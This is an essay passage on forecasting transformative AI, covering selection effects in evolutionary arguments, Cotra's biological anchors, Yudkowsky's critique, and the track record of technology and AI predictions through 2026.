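Evolution's success in producing intelligence on Earth supports Premise 2 less than it seems to. Even if intelligence evolved on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, the inhabitants of that planet would find that evolution had produced them, just as they would if intelligence evolved almost everywhere. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them.

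Shulman compares intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins use to find their way by echoes. We would not expect to find sonar on our planet if it were extraordinarily hard to evolve, so finding it is good evidence that sonar is not that hard to evolve. We can't reason in the same way about intelligence, because intelligent observers would find that intelligence had evolved on their own planet however hard it was to evolve.

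How much we can learn from our own existence depends on a dispute about how to reason as an observer. There are two main proposals:

- The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) tells people to reason as if they were a random member of some group of observers, such as all intelligent beings that ever exist. A hypothesis gains support if a large *share* of that group would see what they see.
- The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that people should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. A hypothesis gains support if a large *number* of observers would see what they see.

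Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1000. A woman who knows this wakes up in one of the rooms and later learns that her room number is 10 or lower.

| Probability of heads | SSA | SIA |
|---|---|---|
| When she wakes up | 1/2 | 1/101 |
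| When she learns that her number is 10 or lower | 100/101 | 1/2 |

Under SSA, she learns nothing from waking up, because everyone wakes up whichever way the coin lands. Her low room number is strong evidence for heads, since everyone has a low number after heads and only 1% do after tails. Under SIA, waking up favours tails by 100 to 1, because there are a hundred times as many people after tails. Her low number then favours heads by the same ratio, which brings her back to even odds.

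Suppose a universe has a million life-bearing planets. Intelligence evolves on 100,000 of them under the "easy" hypothesis and on one under the "hard" hypothesis. Both hypotheses start at 50%, and every civilisation has the same population. Under SSA, with all intelligent beings as the group, the probability of "easy" stays at 50%, because on either hypothesis everybody lives on a planet where intelligence evolved. Under SIA, it rises to 99.999%, because "easy" has 100,000 times as many observers.

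With odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, a believer in SIA would be almost certain that the hard hypothesis was false, even if biologists had evidence that favoured it by a trillion trillion to one. But she can't conclude that intelligence evolves as easily as possible, because humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed and we see no aliens. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, few civilisations would appear as late as ours, and an older one might have settled the Earth before we could evolve.

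Many people find it suspicious to learn so much about biology without looking at any organisms. SIA also implies that anyone who gives any probability above zero to a universe with infinitely many people like us should become certain that we live in one. SSA has a different problem, which is that its conclusions depend on which group someone chooses. If the woman's group includes only people who have learned that their room number is 10 or lower, her number is no longer evidence for heads under SSA.

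Philosophers have not settled this dispute, so a defence of premise 2 that uses SIA rests almost entirely on a contested assumption. A sceptic who prefers SSA can fairly ask for evidence from biology.

### Octopuses, crows and locks

Some of that evidence survives the selection effect. Intelligent observers will always find that their own ancestors became intelligent, but they won't necessarily find other clever animals. When unrelated lineages develop the same ability separately, biologists call it convergent evolution.

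The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses still evolved large nervous systems and good memories, and they use tools. Our line split from the crow line about 300 million years ago and from the elephant line about 100 million years ago. A crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

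Octopuses and crows make it less likely that getting from a simple nervous system to memory and tool use took extraordinary luck. They have a smaller effect on the chance that intelligence as a whole is easy to evolve. Suppose someone gives a 40% chance to intelligence being fairly easy to evolve, and 15% to each of four steps that might be the one enormous barrier: complex cells, the first neurons, the path from simple nervous systems to tool use, and the path from tool use to human-level thought. If octopuses and crows completely rule out the third barrier, the chance that intelligence is fairly easy to evolve rises from 40% to 47%.

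Even that may be too generous. All these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and they may also have inherited some less visible feature that made intelligence possible. Eyes, for example, evolved in many lineages, but all use light-sensitive proteins already present in a common ancestor. Animal minds might also work in a way that can't scale up to human-level thought, just as a chess program can't be extended into a general intelligence.

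No other living species has reached human-level intelligence, but this does not necessarily show that the last stage is hard. The first species to get there might prevent others from following. Humans have taken over the role of dominant tool user and caused many extinctions, so there could be only one such species even if the last stage were easy.

The physicist Brandon Carter used the timing of evolution to argue that intelligence is rare. Nobody knows how long intelligence typically takes to evolve, so he started with a very wide range of possibilities. If it typically took much less than four billion years, we would expect to have appeared earlier. It would be a coincidence if the typical time matched the life of a planet. That leaves the possibility that it usually takes far longer, so most planets like ours become uninhabitable before intelligence evolves.

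The same reasoning limits how many improbable steps there could have been. The economist Robin Hanson imagines people who have an hour to pick five locks by trial and error. On average the locks would take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours, and we hear only about people who open all five in time. In those cases the three hardest locks take about equally long, because anyone who spent ten hours on one of them would have failed. The time left over is also about as long as each hard lock took.

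In Hanson's model of evolution, a hard step is one that would take longer, on average, than the whole period in which a planet can support life. The chance of completing n such steps within a time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ. If T is the whole habitable period, then among planets where intelligence evolves:

P(intelligence evolves by time t) = (t/T)ⁿ

Earth will probably remain habitable for about another 1.1 billion years, so humans appeared about four-fifths of the way through. If intelligence requires seven hard steps, 21% (0.8⁷) of the planets that produce it would do so this early. With twenty steps the figure is about 1%, and with a hundred it is about one in five billion. Evolution therefore probably didn't depend on a long series of lucky accidents. But the model can't show how hard each step was, so a single step with odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would still be consistent with when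 humans appeared.

The model also implies that more than one hard step is unlikely to have occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. If so, the gap between an AI as capable as a chimpanzee and one as capable as a person might be small. Earlier hard steps may not matter to engineers, who already have computers and don't need to reinvent cells. A hard step in the evolution of neurons would matter more if artificial neurons lack something important that real ones have.

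Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA strongly supports premise 2, while the evidence under SSA is mixed and perhaps gives moderate support. This seems right, though under SSA most of that support concerns the evolution of brains after the first nervous systems. Someone who doubts that AGI is coming soon therefore has a reason to lower her probability that intelligence is extraordinarily hard to produce, but this evidence doesn't show how long engineers will take.

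### Could computers repeat evolution?

People can try to predict a date from the argument from evolutionary algorithms by estimating how much computation evolution used and when computers will match it. Shulman and Bostrom start by estimating the number of neurons. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, and if each has as many neurons as a fruit fly (10⁵), together they have 10²⁴. Shulman and Bostrom multiply this by ten to include all other animals, which gives 10²⁵ neurons. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, a computer would have to simulate these neurons at a billion times their natural speed.

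The computation needed to simulate a neuron depends on how much detail matters. Simulating one second of a neuron's activity takes about 1,000 arithmetic operations with a simple model, 1.2 million with a realistic electrical model, and about ten billion with the most detailed models. Models that treat many neurons together might need only a few operations per neuron. Shulman and Bostrom give a total of 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second, sustained for a year, although multiplying their own figures gives about 10³⁴ at the low end.

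When they wrote, the fastest supercomputer was Japan's K computer, which performed 10¹⁶ operations per second. They calculated that even a century of progress at the usual rate would not close the gap.

AI companies now use far more computation than that. According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run by mid-2026 was still the one for xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations in total. The K computer would have needed about 1,600 years to do this. The largest runs have grown about fivefold each year, so those of late 2026 may be near 5 × 10²⁷ operations. A year at 10³¹ operations per second is about 3 × 10³⁸ operations, still some 60 billion times more than those late 2026 runs.

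Engineers wouldn't have to repeat everything that evolution did. Much of natural selection went into things like the contest between immune systems and parasites, and mutations that had always been fatal kept recurring. Engineers could select for intelligence directly, with tests that gradually get harder. Shulman and Bostrom think these shortcuts might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and they see no good way to choose between these figures.

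That uncertainty makes the estimate useless for predicting when transformative AI will arrive. The largest reduction in computation brings the lowest estimate down to about 3 × 10¹³ operations in total, which a laptop can do in minutes, while the smallest reduction leaves the highest estimate at about 3 × 10⁴⁶. The calculation also leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' bodies and surroundings. And if evolution needed a vast number of planets to succeed once, engineers might have to simulate many of them.

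### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra used several such comparisons to produce a full timeline for Open Philanthropy. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI with the methods of that year, and when a company could afford it. Three quantities from biology helped her answer the first question:

- **A human lifetime.** She estimated that a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Over the 32 years from birth to peak productivity, this comes to 10²⁴. She multiplied it by about 1,000, mainly because AI systems needed much more experience than people to learn a skill.
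- **Evolution.** She assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, each with a nervous system like that of a tiny worm, performing 10⁴ operations per second. Over the roughly 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons, the total is 10⁴¹.
- **The genome.** Human DNA holds about 750 million bytes of information, so she considered an AI with that many adjustable numbers, or parameters. It would perform 10¹⁶ operations per second and learn from examples that each lasted about five years. With roughly one example per parameter, training would take about 10³³ operations.

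Cotra gave most weight to a fourth approach, based on a hypothetical neural network of the usual design that did about ten times as much computation per second as a brain. The computation needed to train it depended on how long it had to work on a task before anyone could tell whether a change had improved its performance. The middle estimates in the table come from a summary by Epoch AI, and the weights are Cotra's.

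| Basis for the estimate | Operations needed | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, tasks of up to 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, tasks of up to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, tasks of up to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

The lifetime figure is above 10²⁷ because she ruled out amounts of computation that companies had already tried and gave less weight to slightly larger amounts. She also thought that transformative AI would very probably need less computation than evolution had used. Training AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft, took less computation than one second of evolution, yet AlphaStar could do far more than the first animals with neurons.

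To estimate a date, Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, and that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would grow until it reached 1% of the richest country's GDP. The model gave transformative AI about an 8% chance of being affordable before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. She rounded the median to 2050.

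### Does biology constrain the date?

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021) argues in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that the whole method is a mistake. He presents his case as a series of imaginary conversations, the first with Moravec in 1988. Moravec expected human-level AI around 2010 because he estimated that the brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second and that supercomputers would match it by about then. Supercomputers had that much computing power by 2008, but no one had built human-level AI.

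Yudkowsky argues that the date AGI arrives depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot only the first of these on a graph. Knowing how much computation evolution used does not help them predict the date, because engineers will use computation so differently. He points out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody concludes that AGI will arrive when computers have 20 watts of power.

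Yudkowsky's comparison with watts is a good warning, but it proves less than he wants. Computers used 20 watts long ago, and more electricity alone would not have made them intelligent. But more computation has made AI systems more capable, so it is at least reasonable to ask how much would be enough. His point about knowledge is harder to answer. Researchers keep looking for methods that need less computation, so an estimate based on today's best method is likely to be too high.

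Yudkowsky also says that anyone who claims to predict something new about the distant future has "a significant burden of prior skepticism to overcome". He exempts the claim that AGI will arrive eventually, because brains show that the problem has a solution and researchers keep making progress on it. The burden falls on anyone who gives a date, even a late one, and he himself expected AGI before 2050.

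Six years later, the median of 2050 looks late. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains why, using an analysis by John Crox. Cotra's assumptions implied that effective computation, which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power, would grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year. It grew by a factor of about 10.7. She was close on spending and prices, but she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, when they became about three times as efficient each year. Her estimate for algorithms came mainly from a study of image classifiers, and she had written that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

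The error can change a forecast by about ten years. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train. If transformative AI needs 10³⁵, effective computation has to grow by twelve orders of magnitude, which takes about 22 years at 3.6 times a year and about 12 years at 10.7. When Crox put the newer growth rates into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, the forecast was AGI in 2030.

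Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was probably too late, and that the weak point was progress in knowledge. But he also expected researchers to find a new approach that would make the calculation irrelevant, and the retrospective argues that this hasn't happened. Progress has been smoother and easier to measure than he expected. The corrected date of 2030 agrees with current opinion, but it isn't a successful prediction yet, because the correction came after people had already shortened their timelines.

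The forecast was corrected from the 2050s to 2030 because engineers had improved their methods faster than Cotra expected, not because any of the biological figures changed. The retrospective adds that using only the brain-sized network with tasks lasting hours or days would have produced almost the same forecast. The evolution figure therefore made little difference, even though it was about ten trillion times larger than the lifetime figure. The AI Futures Project has since built a model that uses recent AI systems instead of animals to estimate the computation needed, based on the length of the coding tasks those systems can complete.

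On Cotra's figures, training Grok 4 took about as much computation as fifty seconds of evolution. Natural selection could not have produced a competent programmer in fifty seconds, so engineers clearly need less computation than it did. They had help that evolution lacked, because Grok 4 learned from text written by people, who had already evolved. We know how much less computation engineers need only because companies trained the systems and tested them. A forecaster can cite evolution against someone who says that intelligence requires a designer, and the independently evolved intelligence of octopuses and crows against someone who thinks that every advance in brains was wildly improbable. To defend a forecast of 2030 or 2050, she has to rely on what engineers have done.

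## What does the record of past technology predictions show?

People on both sides of the timelines debate use past mistakes about technology to shift the burden of proof to their opponents. Those with short timelines ask why anyone should trust today's doubters when scientists dismissed flight and nuclear power shortly before they arrived. Those with long timelines cite the AI researchers who expected machines to do all human work by 1980 as a reason to doubt their successors.

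### Famous mistakes

In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, another physicist, read about the speech in *The Times*. He later recalled that it annoyed him, and that he thought of a nuclear chain reaction soon afterwards. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team started a nuclear chain reaction in Chicago.

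On 9 October 1903, two days after Samuel Langley's flying machine fell into the Potomac River, a *New York Times* editorial guessed that a working one might take one million to ten million years. Later that month, the astronomer Simon Newcomb suggested in *The Independent* that flight might be one of the problems people can never solve. The Wright brothers flew on 17 December. In a speech in Paris in 1908, Wilbur Wright admitted that he had told his brother in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years, and said he had avoided predictions ever since.

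Other predictions were too optimistic, and the best-known of these are about AI. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1960 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected the problem of creating AI to be "substantially solved" within a generation.

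People also often cite more recent predictions about fusion and self-driving cars. The physicist Homi Bhabha told a United Nations conference in 1955 that scientists would learn to control fusion within two decades. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million driverless taxis on the road the following year. Tesla had none in 2020, although its rival Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix that October.

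Some of these quotations are weaker evidence than they look. Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down many early AI forecasts and read them in context. In the passage about machines doing any work a man can do, Simon added that people would keep an advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with others face to face. A 1970 article in *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article contained other errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald" and misspelling the name of the robot it was about.

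Rutherford was talking about firing particles at atoms. Most of the particles missed, and he was right that this method would never be a useful source of power. But he was wrong to dismiss the whole idea of atomic power because one method failed. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who attacked AI research in 1965, sometimes made the same mistake. He wrote that digital computers could not do certain things when he meant computers programmed by the methods of the time. Muehlhauser finds that he was largely right about those methods, and for roughly the right reasons.

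Even accurate quotations prove little, because people choose predictions that turned out to be wrong. Nobody quotes the engineers who thought in 1850 that powered flight was at least fifty years away. A reader of Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) illustrated part of the problem with a twenty-sided die. Suppose a thousand people each roll one until they get a 1. Before every roll, each person correctly expects to need another twenty rolls on average. Just before their own last roll, all thousand still say "about twenty more", and all of them look too pessimistic. About 46 people will still be rolling after sixty tries, and their first forecasts look too optimistic. Anyone could collect quotations of either kind, even though every forecaster is rational.

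Successful predictions are also a selected sample. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews describes people who bet their careers on AI in the 2010s, when he thought it a bad bet, and who went on to co-found Anthropic or lead important research. But people who bet on a technology that went nowhere rarely become famous enough for a journalist to write about them. The people Matthews describes also bet that AI would matter, not that it would arrive in a particular year.

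### The fire alarm essay

Yudkowsky uses the examples from flight and nuclear physics to argue that nobody should wait for a clear sign before preparing for AGI. He cites a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in questionnaires. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but nobody reported it in five of the eight groups of three. When a student was with two actors who pretended not to care, the student responded 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks people stay put because they are afraid of looking foolish, and that a fire alarm works by making it socially acceptable to leave. He expects no such alarm for AGI, because people will be able to dispute every sign that it is near.

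People arguing about AI timelines cite past predictions as evidence that even experts can't foresee breakthroughs. Two years before he flew, Wilbur Wright thought flight was fifty years away, and Yudkowsky says that Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. Yudkowsky gives two reasons for such errors. Progress depends on what the best-informed people know, and most experts know less than they do. Experts also judge how hard a task is with today's tools, but somebody will attempt it with better ones.

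Yudkowsky once asked a panel of AI experts, most of whom had agreed that AGI was far away, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named emptying a dishwasher without breaking any dishes, and the other named scoring 80 to 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. He concluded that people who can't say what is impossible in two years have no basis for saying what is impossible in ten.

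This is a good question for a confident sceptic, but slow progress over ten years can be easier to predict than a single result within two years. Someone may not know which tests AI will pass next year and still have reasons to think that replacing every worker will take decades.

People also tend to take more from the historical argument than it supports. Yudkowsky claims that experts say "fifty years" both when a technology really is fifty years away and when it is much closer. Suppose they call a technology decades away 90% of the time when it is less than five years off, and 99% of the time when it is not. Hearing them say so would have a likelihood ratio of about 0.9, which would lower a 20% chance of arrival within five years to about 19%. So the experts' doubt is almost worthless as evidence against a short timeline, but a short timeline still needs support of its own. One reader who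 expected AGI later than Yudkowsky did made the related point that if outsiders see no sign of a secret breakthrough, that is still weak evidence that there isn't one.

The Fermi example is also weaker evidence that experts predict badly than it looks. In Szilard's account, Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", and when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, he said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent isn't remote if we may die of it. Things with a 10% chance happen one time in ten, so Fermi's estimate may have been sensible given what he knew in 1939. The story is better evidence for Rabi's view about when to act.

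Katja Grace (2021), who studies AI forecasts at the research group AI Impacts, disputes the idea that people wait for an alarm before they act on a danger. She points out that alarms don't reliably get people out of buildings. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a fire alarm was ringing as well, and the participant surrounded by calm actors still stayed. She thinks people usually respond to danger because evidence builds up, discussion grows, and a few of them risk embarrassment by speaking early, and that fear of embarrassment slows this process without stopping it.

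Events since then fit her account rather better. Yudkowsky expected that calling AGI ten years away would become acceptable only very shortly before it arrived. By 2026 many researchers say so openly, though the field is still divided on whether it is true. So either AGI is very near, or opinion can shift a long way without an alarm.

### Counting forecasts instead of quoting them

Choosing a group of forecasts before scoring them avoids the problem of hand-picked examples. A 1972 survey, one of the earliest, comes close to this for AI. In it, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when computers would show adult human intelligence. Muehlhauser reports that 27% said within twenty years, 32% said twenty to fifty years, and 42% said more than fifty. The first group was wrong, but it was a minority, even though the survey took place at the end of a period remembered for excessive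 optimism.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, used a much larger collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which researchers at the Singularity Institute had found by searching the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, taking the middle of any range. He and Sotala found little support for the popular joke that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 forecasters whose life expectancy they could estimate, only 12 gave a date within five years of their expected death. They found more support for the joke that AI is always about twenty years away, since a third of what they took to be expert predictions fell 16 to 25 years ahead.

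Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked the same as those of non-experts, and the same as 15 predictions that had already failed. The finding about experts, which people still repeat, came from a misread spreadsheet. In *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, a post for AI Impacts, Grace showed that the column they had used recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it. Ray Kurzweil and four others appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Both Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong produced new figures. Among people working on AGI, 54% of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead and 8% were for more than 75 years ahead. For other AI researchers, the figures were 27% and 23%.

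Different kinds of expert give different dates, and the people who chose to work on AGI are the most optimistic, but this doesn't show which group is right. The sample is also narrow. Muehlhauser looked at an edited version with 65 forecasts and found that about 70% came from the first AI scientists, a close-knit circle of 1990s futurists, or people one blogger had interviewed.

Repeatedly predicting that AI is twenty years away is more defensible than it sounds. If the chance of success were a constant 3.4% a year, there would always be an even chance of success within the next twenty years. But at that rate, there was only a 9% chance of no success between 1956 and the end of 2026. Someone who has said "twenty years" all along should by now have lowered their estimate of the annual chance, unless they can point to new evidence that raises it.

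Nobody can score most of these forecasts yet because human-level AI has not clearly arrived, but more results are available for other technologies. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* describes a study he commissioned from Arb Research. He wanted people who had thought about future technology but had not become famous for being right, so he chose the three best-known science-fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction, extracted every prediction it could find, and judged whether each had come true. It also rated how far each prediction departed from the common view of its time. The table covers only predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead and were clear enough to judge.

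| Writer | All predictions correct | Difficult predictions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Isaac Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Arthur C. Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Robert Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

Asimov wrote in 1964 that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though a human expedition would be in planning. Clarke wrote in 1949 that robot explorers would be all over Mars by 1983. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, calls the overall record not great but not terrible. Karnofsky thinks the much more carefully prepared forecasts of transformative AI should do at least as well.

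The engineer Dan Luu reached a much harsher verdict in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (2022). He assessed futurists from Wikipedia's list of well-known ones and found that all had poor records. Kurzweil scored 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku 3%, and Patrick Dixon, the best of those he could score, 10%. Luu found that they tended to apply one or two big ideas, such as exponential growth, to subjects they knew only superficially, and seldom examined their own mistakes. In 2001, for example, Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to human life expectancy each year and would be adding more than a year every year within a decade. The actual gain in the United States was about 0.2 years a year. By 2016 he had moved the date to 2029, which was 13 years away.

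Luu also found people with good records, who mostly had deep knowledge of the field they were predicting. But he chose them from memory after the futurists had all done badly, and he acknowledges that this could bias the comparison. Deep knowledge plausibly improves predictions, which is consistent with other research on forecasting, but his data can't establish that it does.

Accuracy scores depend heavily on who assigns them. Admirers credit Kurzweil with 86% accuracy, but Luu checked the list of predictions behind that figure and arrived at 7%. Another project, which Karnofsky cites, assessed Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 and found about as many true as false. A follow-up project found almost three times as many false as true among his predictions for 2019.

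A hit rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the predictions were, since anyone can score 100% by predicting that the sun will rise. Muehlhauser had this problem when he reviewed long-range forecasts for Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*. Most of the forecasts were too vague to judge, few came with probabilities, and there was usually no simple forecasting method to compare them with.

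The record of Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's *The Year 2000*, among the most respected works of professional futurism, bears on timelines. About 45% of its forecasts were right, but Muehlhauser reads Kahn and Wiener as having been 90 to 95% confident. Karnofsky replies that being right nearly half the time about interesting questions is useful, however sure they sounded. He is right that such forecasters can be worth listening to, but anyone who had relied on their stated confidence when planning would have been badly prepared.

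### Forecasts of AI since 2020

Recent forecasts are easier to judge because forecasters gave probabilities for precise questions. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected predictions from 169 people. They included experts on the risks and superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the first 38 questions to have an answer. The table shows the probability each group had given to what AI achieved.

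| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. On each question, the outcome favours the experts by a likelihood ratio between two and four. Multiplying the four ratios would give about 65, but that treats the questions as independent. Language models improved faster than most people expected, which affected all four questions, so the combined evidence is probably much closer in strength to the evidence from a single question.

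Superforecasters sometimes overestimate technology too. In the same tournament, both they and the experts expected far too much of green technology. The experts' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a formula that extended the current trend.

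Some earlier forecasts of AI progress were too slow and others too fast. In a 2016 survey, AI researchers expected a machine to write simple sorting programs by 2026, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* dates that achievement to 2021. They also expected machines to beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by 2020 and to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, but neither had happened when Asterisk checked. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) reports that an analysis of 64 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, all settled by mid-2021, found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred.

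People with short timelines have a record too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores 421 people who answered a survey around the start of that year. Half of them expected machines that outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were mostly close:

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
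| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasters were too optimistic about one test, too pessimistic about two, and much too pessimistic about revenue. The revenue result fits poorly with the claim that enthusiasts predict test scores well but overrate AI's usefulness. Forecasters who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as those who expected them later, so the results give little reason to trust one group over the other about the date.

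*AI 2027*, the scenario Kokotajlo co-wrote, is a clearer case of a forecast that was too fast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, which also published the scenario, found that its measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the predicted speed. The scenario had AI reaching 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but the best score was 74.5%. AI was also speeding up research less than the scenario implied, although OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead. The AI Futures Project was grading its own work, and other ways of averaging the same predictions give 75% or 84%, but nearly every method shows slower progress than the scenario predicted.

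A later surprise, in mathematics, went in the opposite direction. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous open problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The median forecast, spread evenly over the fifteen years to 2040, would have put the chance of such a success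 in the first year at about 4%.

In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of a problem that needs insight and whose solution date nobody can sensibly predict. They added that, given its age, it probably wouldn't be solved soon. It was solved fourteen years later, with a tool that did not exist when they wrote. This is one early success among many questions, most of which have not reached their deadlines, so it can't show that the whole panel is too cautious.

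### How far should a forecaster correct?

These forecasts need different corrections. There is some reason to move published dates for human-level AI later. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* identifies two likely biases: optimists are more likely to become AI experts, and optimistic predictions are more likely to get published. Experts and superforecasters underestimated test scores from 2022 to 2025, so their forecasts of scores need to move up. Forecasters with short timelines need hardly any correction on test scores, but *AI 2027* needed a slower timeline.

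The size of a correction is even harder to settle than its direction, because one year's results are too little to establish the speed of the next. At 65% of the predicted speed, events expected to take two years take about three. The AI Futures Project applied that figure to the most dramatic part of its scenario, a rapid climb to superintelligence during 2027, and the climb moved to between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing and staff moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Yet by November 2026 the group thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027.

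Accuracy on short-term questions is also a poor guide to who is right about long-term ones. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the first 38 questions and their beliefs about dangers later in the century. Being right about 2025 therefore doesn't give sceptics or enthusiasts authority on 2050.

The record supports widening timeline distributions much more than shifting them earlier or later. Armstrong and Sotala called for a dramatic increase in uncertainty, and that advice holds despite their mistake about experts, because it also rests on how widely the predictions disagreed. But a very wide range is hard to plan with, even if it is unlikely to be wrong. The AI pioneer John McCarthy, for example, used to say that an intelligent machine might take from four to four hundred years.

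Sam, the invented forecaster with a narrow distribution around 2046, gives transformative AI a 5% chance of arriving by the end of 2036 and a 5% chance of arriving after 2066. Suppose the record persuades him that his method has a one in four chance of being unreliable, and that if it is, he would accept Ruth's distribution, which gives each of those outcomes 30%. This moderate widening raises both of his figures to about 11% and leaves his median at 2046. To keep them at 5%, he has to show why his method should work better than those of earlier forecasters. Ruth has less to change because her distribution is already wide.

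## Must the person who expects a trend to continue prove it, or the person who expects it to break?

In 2026 two essays on the Effective Altruism Forum put the burden of proof on opposite sides. The January post *beware of non evidence based argumentation* put it on people who forecast AGI soon, and treated the claim that current progress is leading to AGI as extraordinary. In May, *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (Schubert, 2026) put it on people who expect AI's growth to slow.

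Schubert starts from a cautious rule that many sceptics share, which is to trust clear measurements more than hunches or long chains of reasoning. He thinks this rule may have favoured long timelines ten years ago, when forecasters had little to measure. They now have several years of data on what AI can do and how much people pay for it. Very long timelines would require revenue growth to slow dramatically, so he thinks anyone who expects such a slowdown must argue for it. He accepts that technical obstacles or politics could delay AI, but denies that assuming a delay is still the cautious position.

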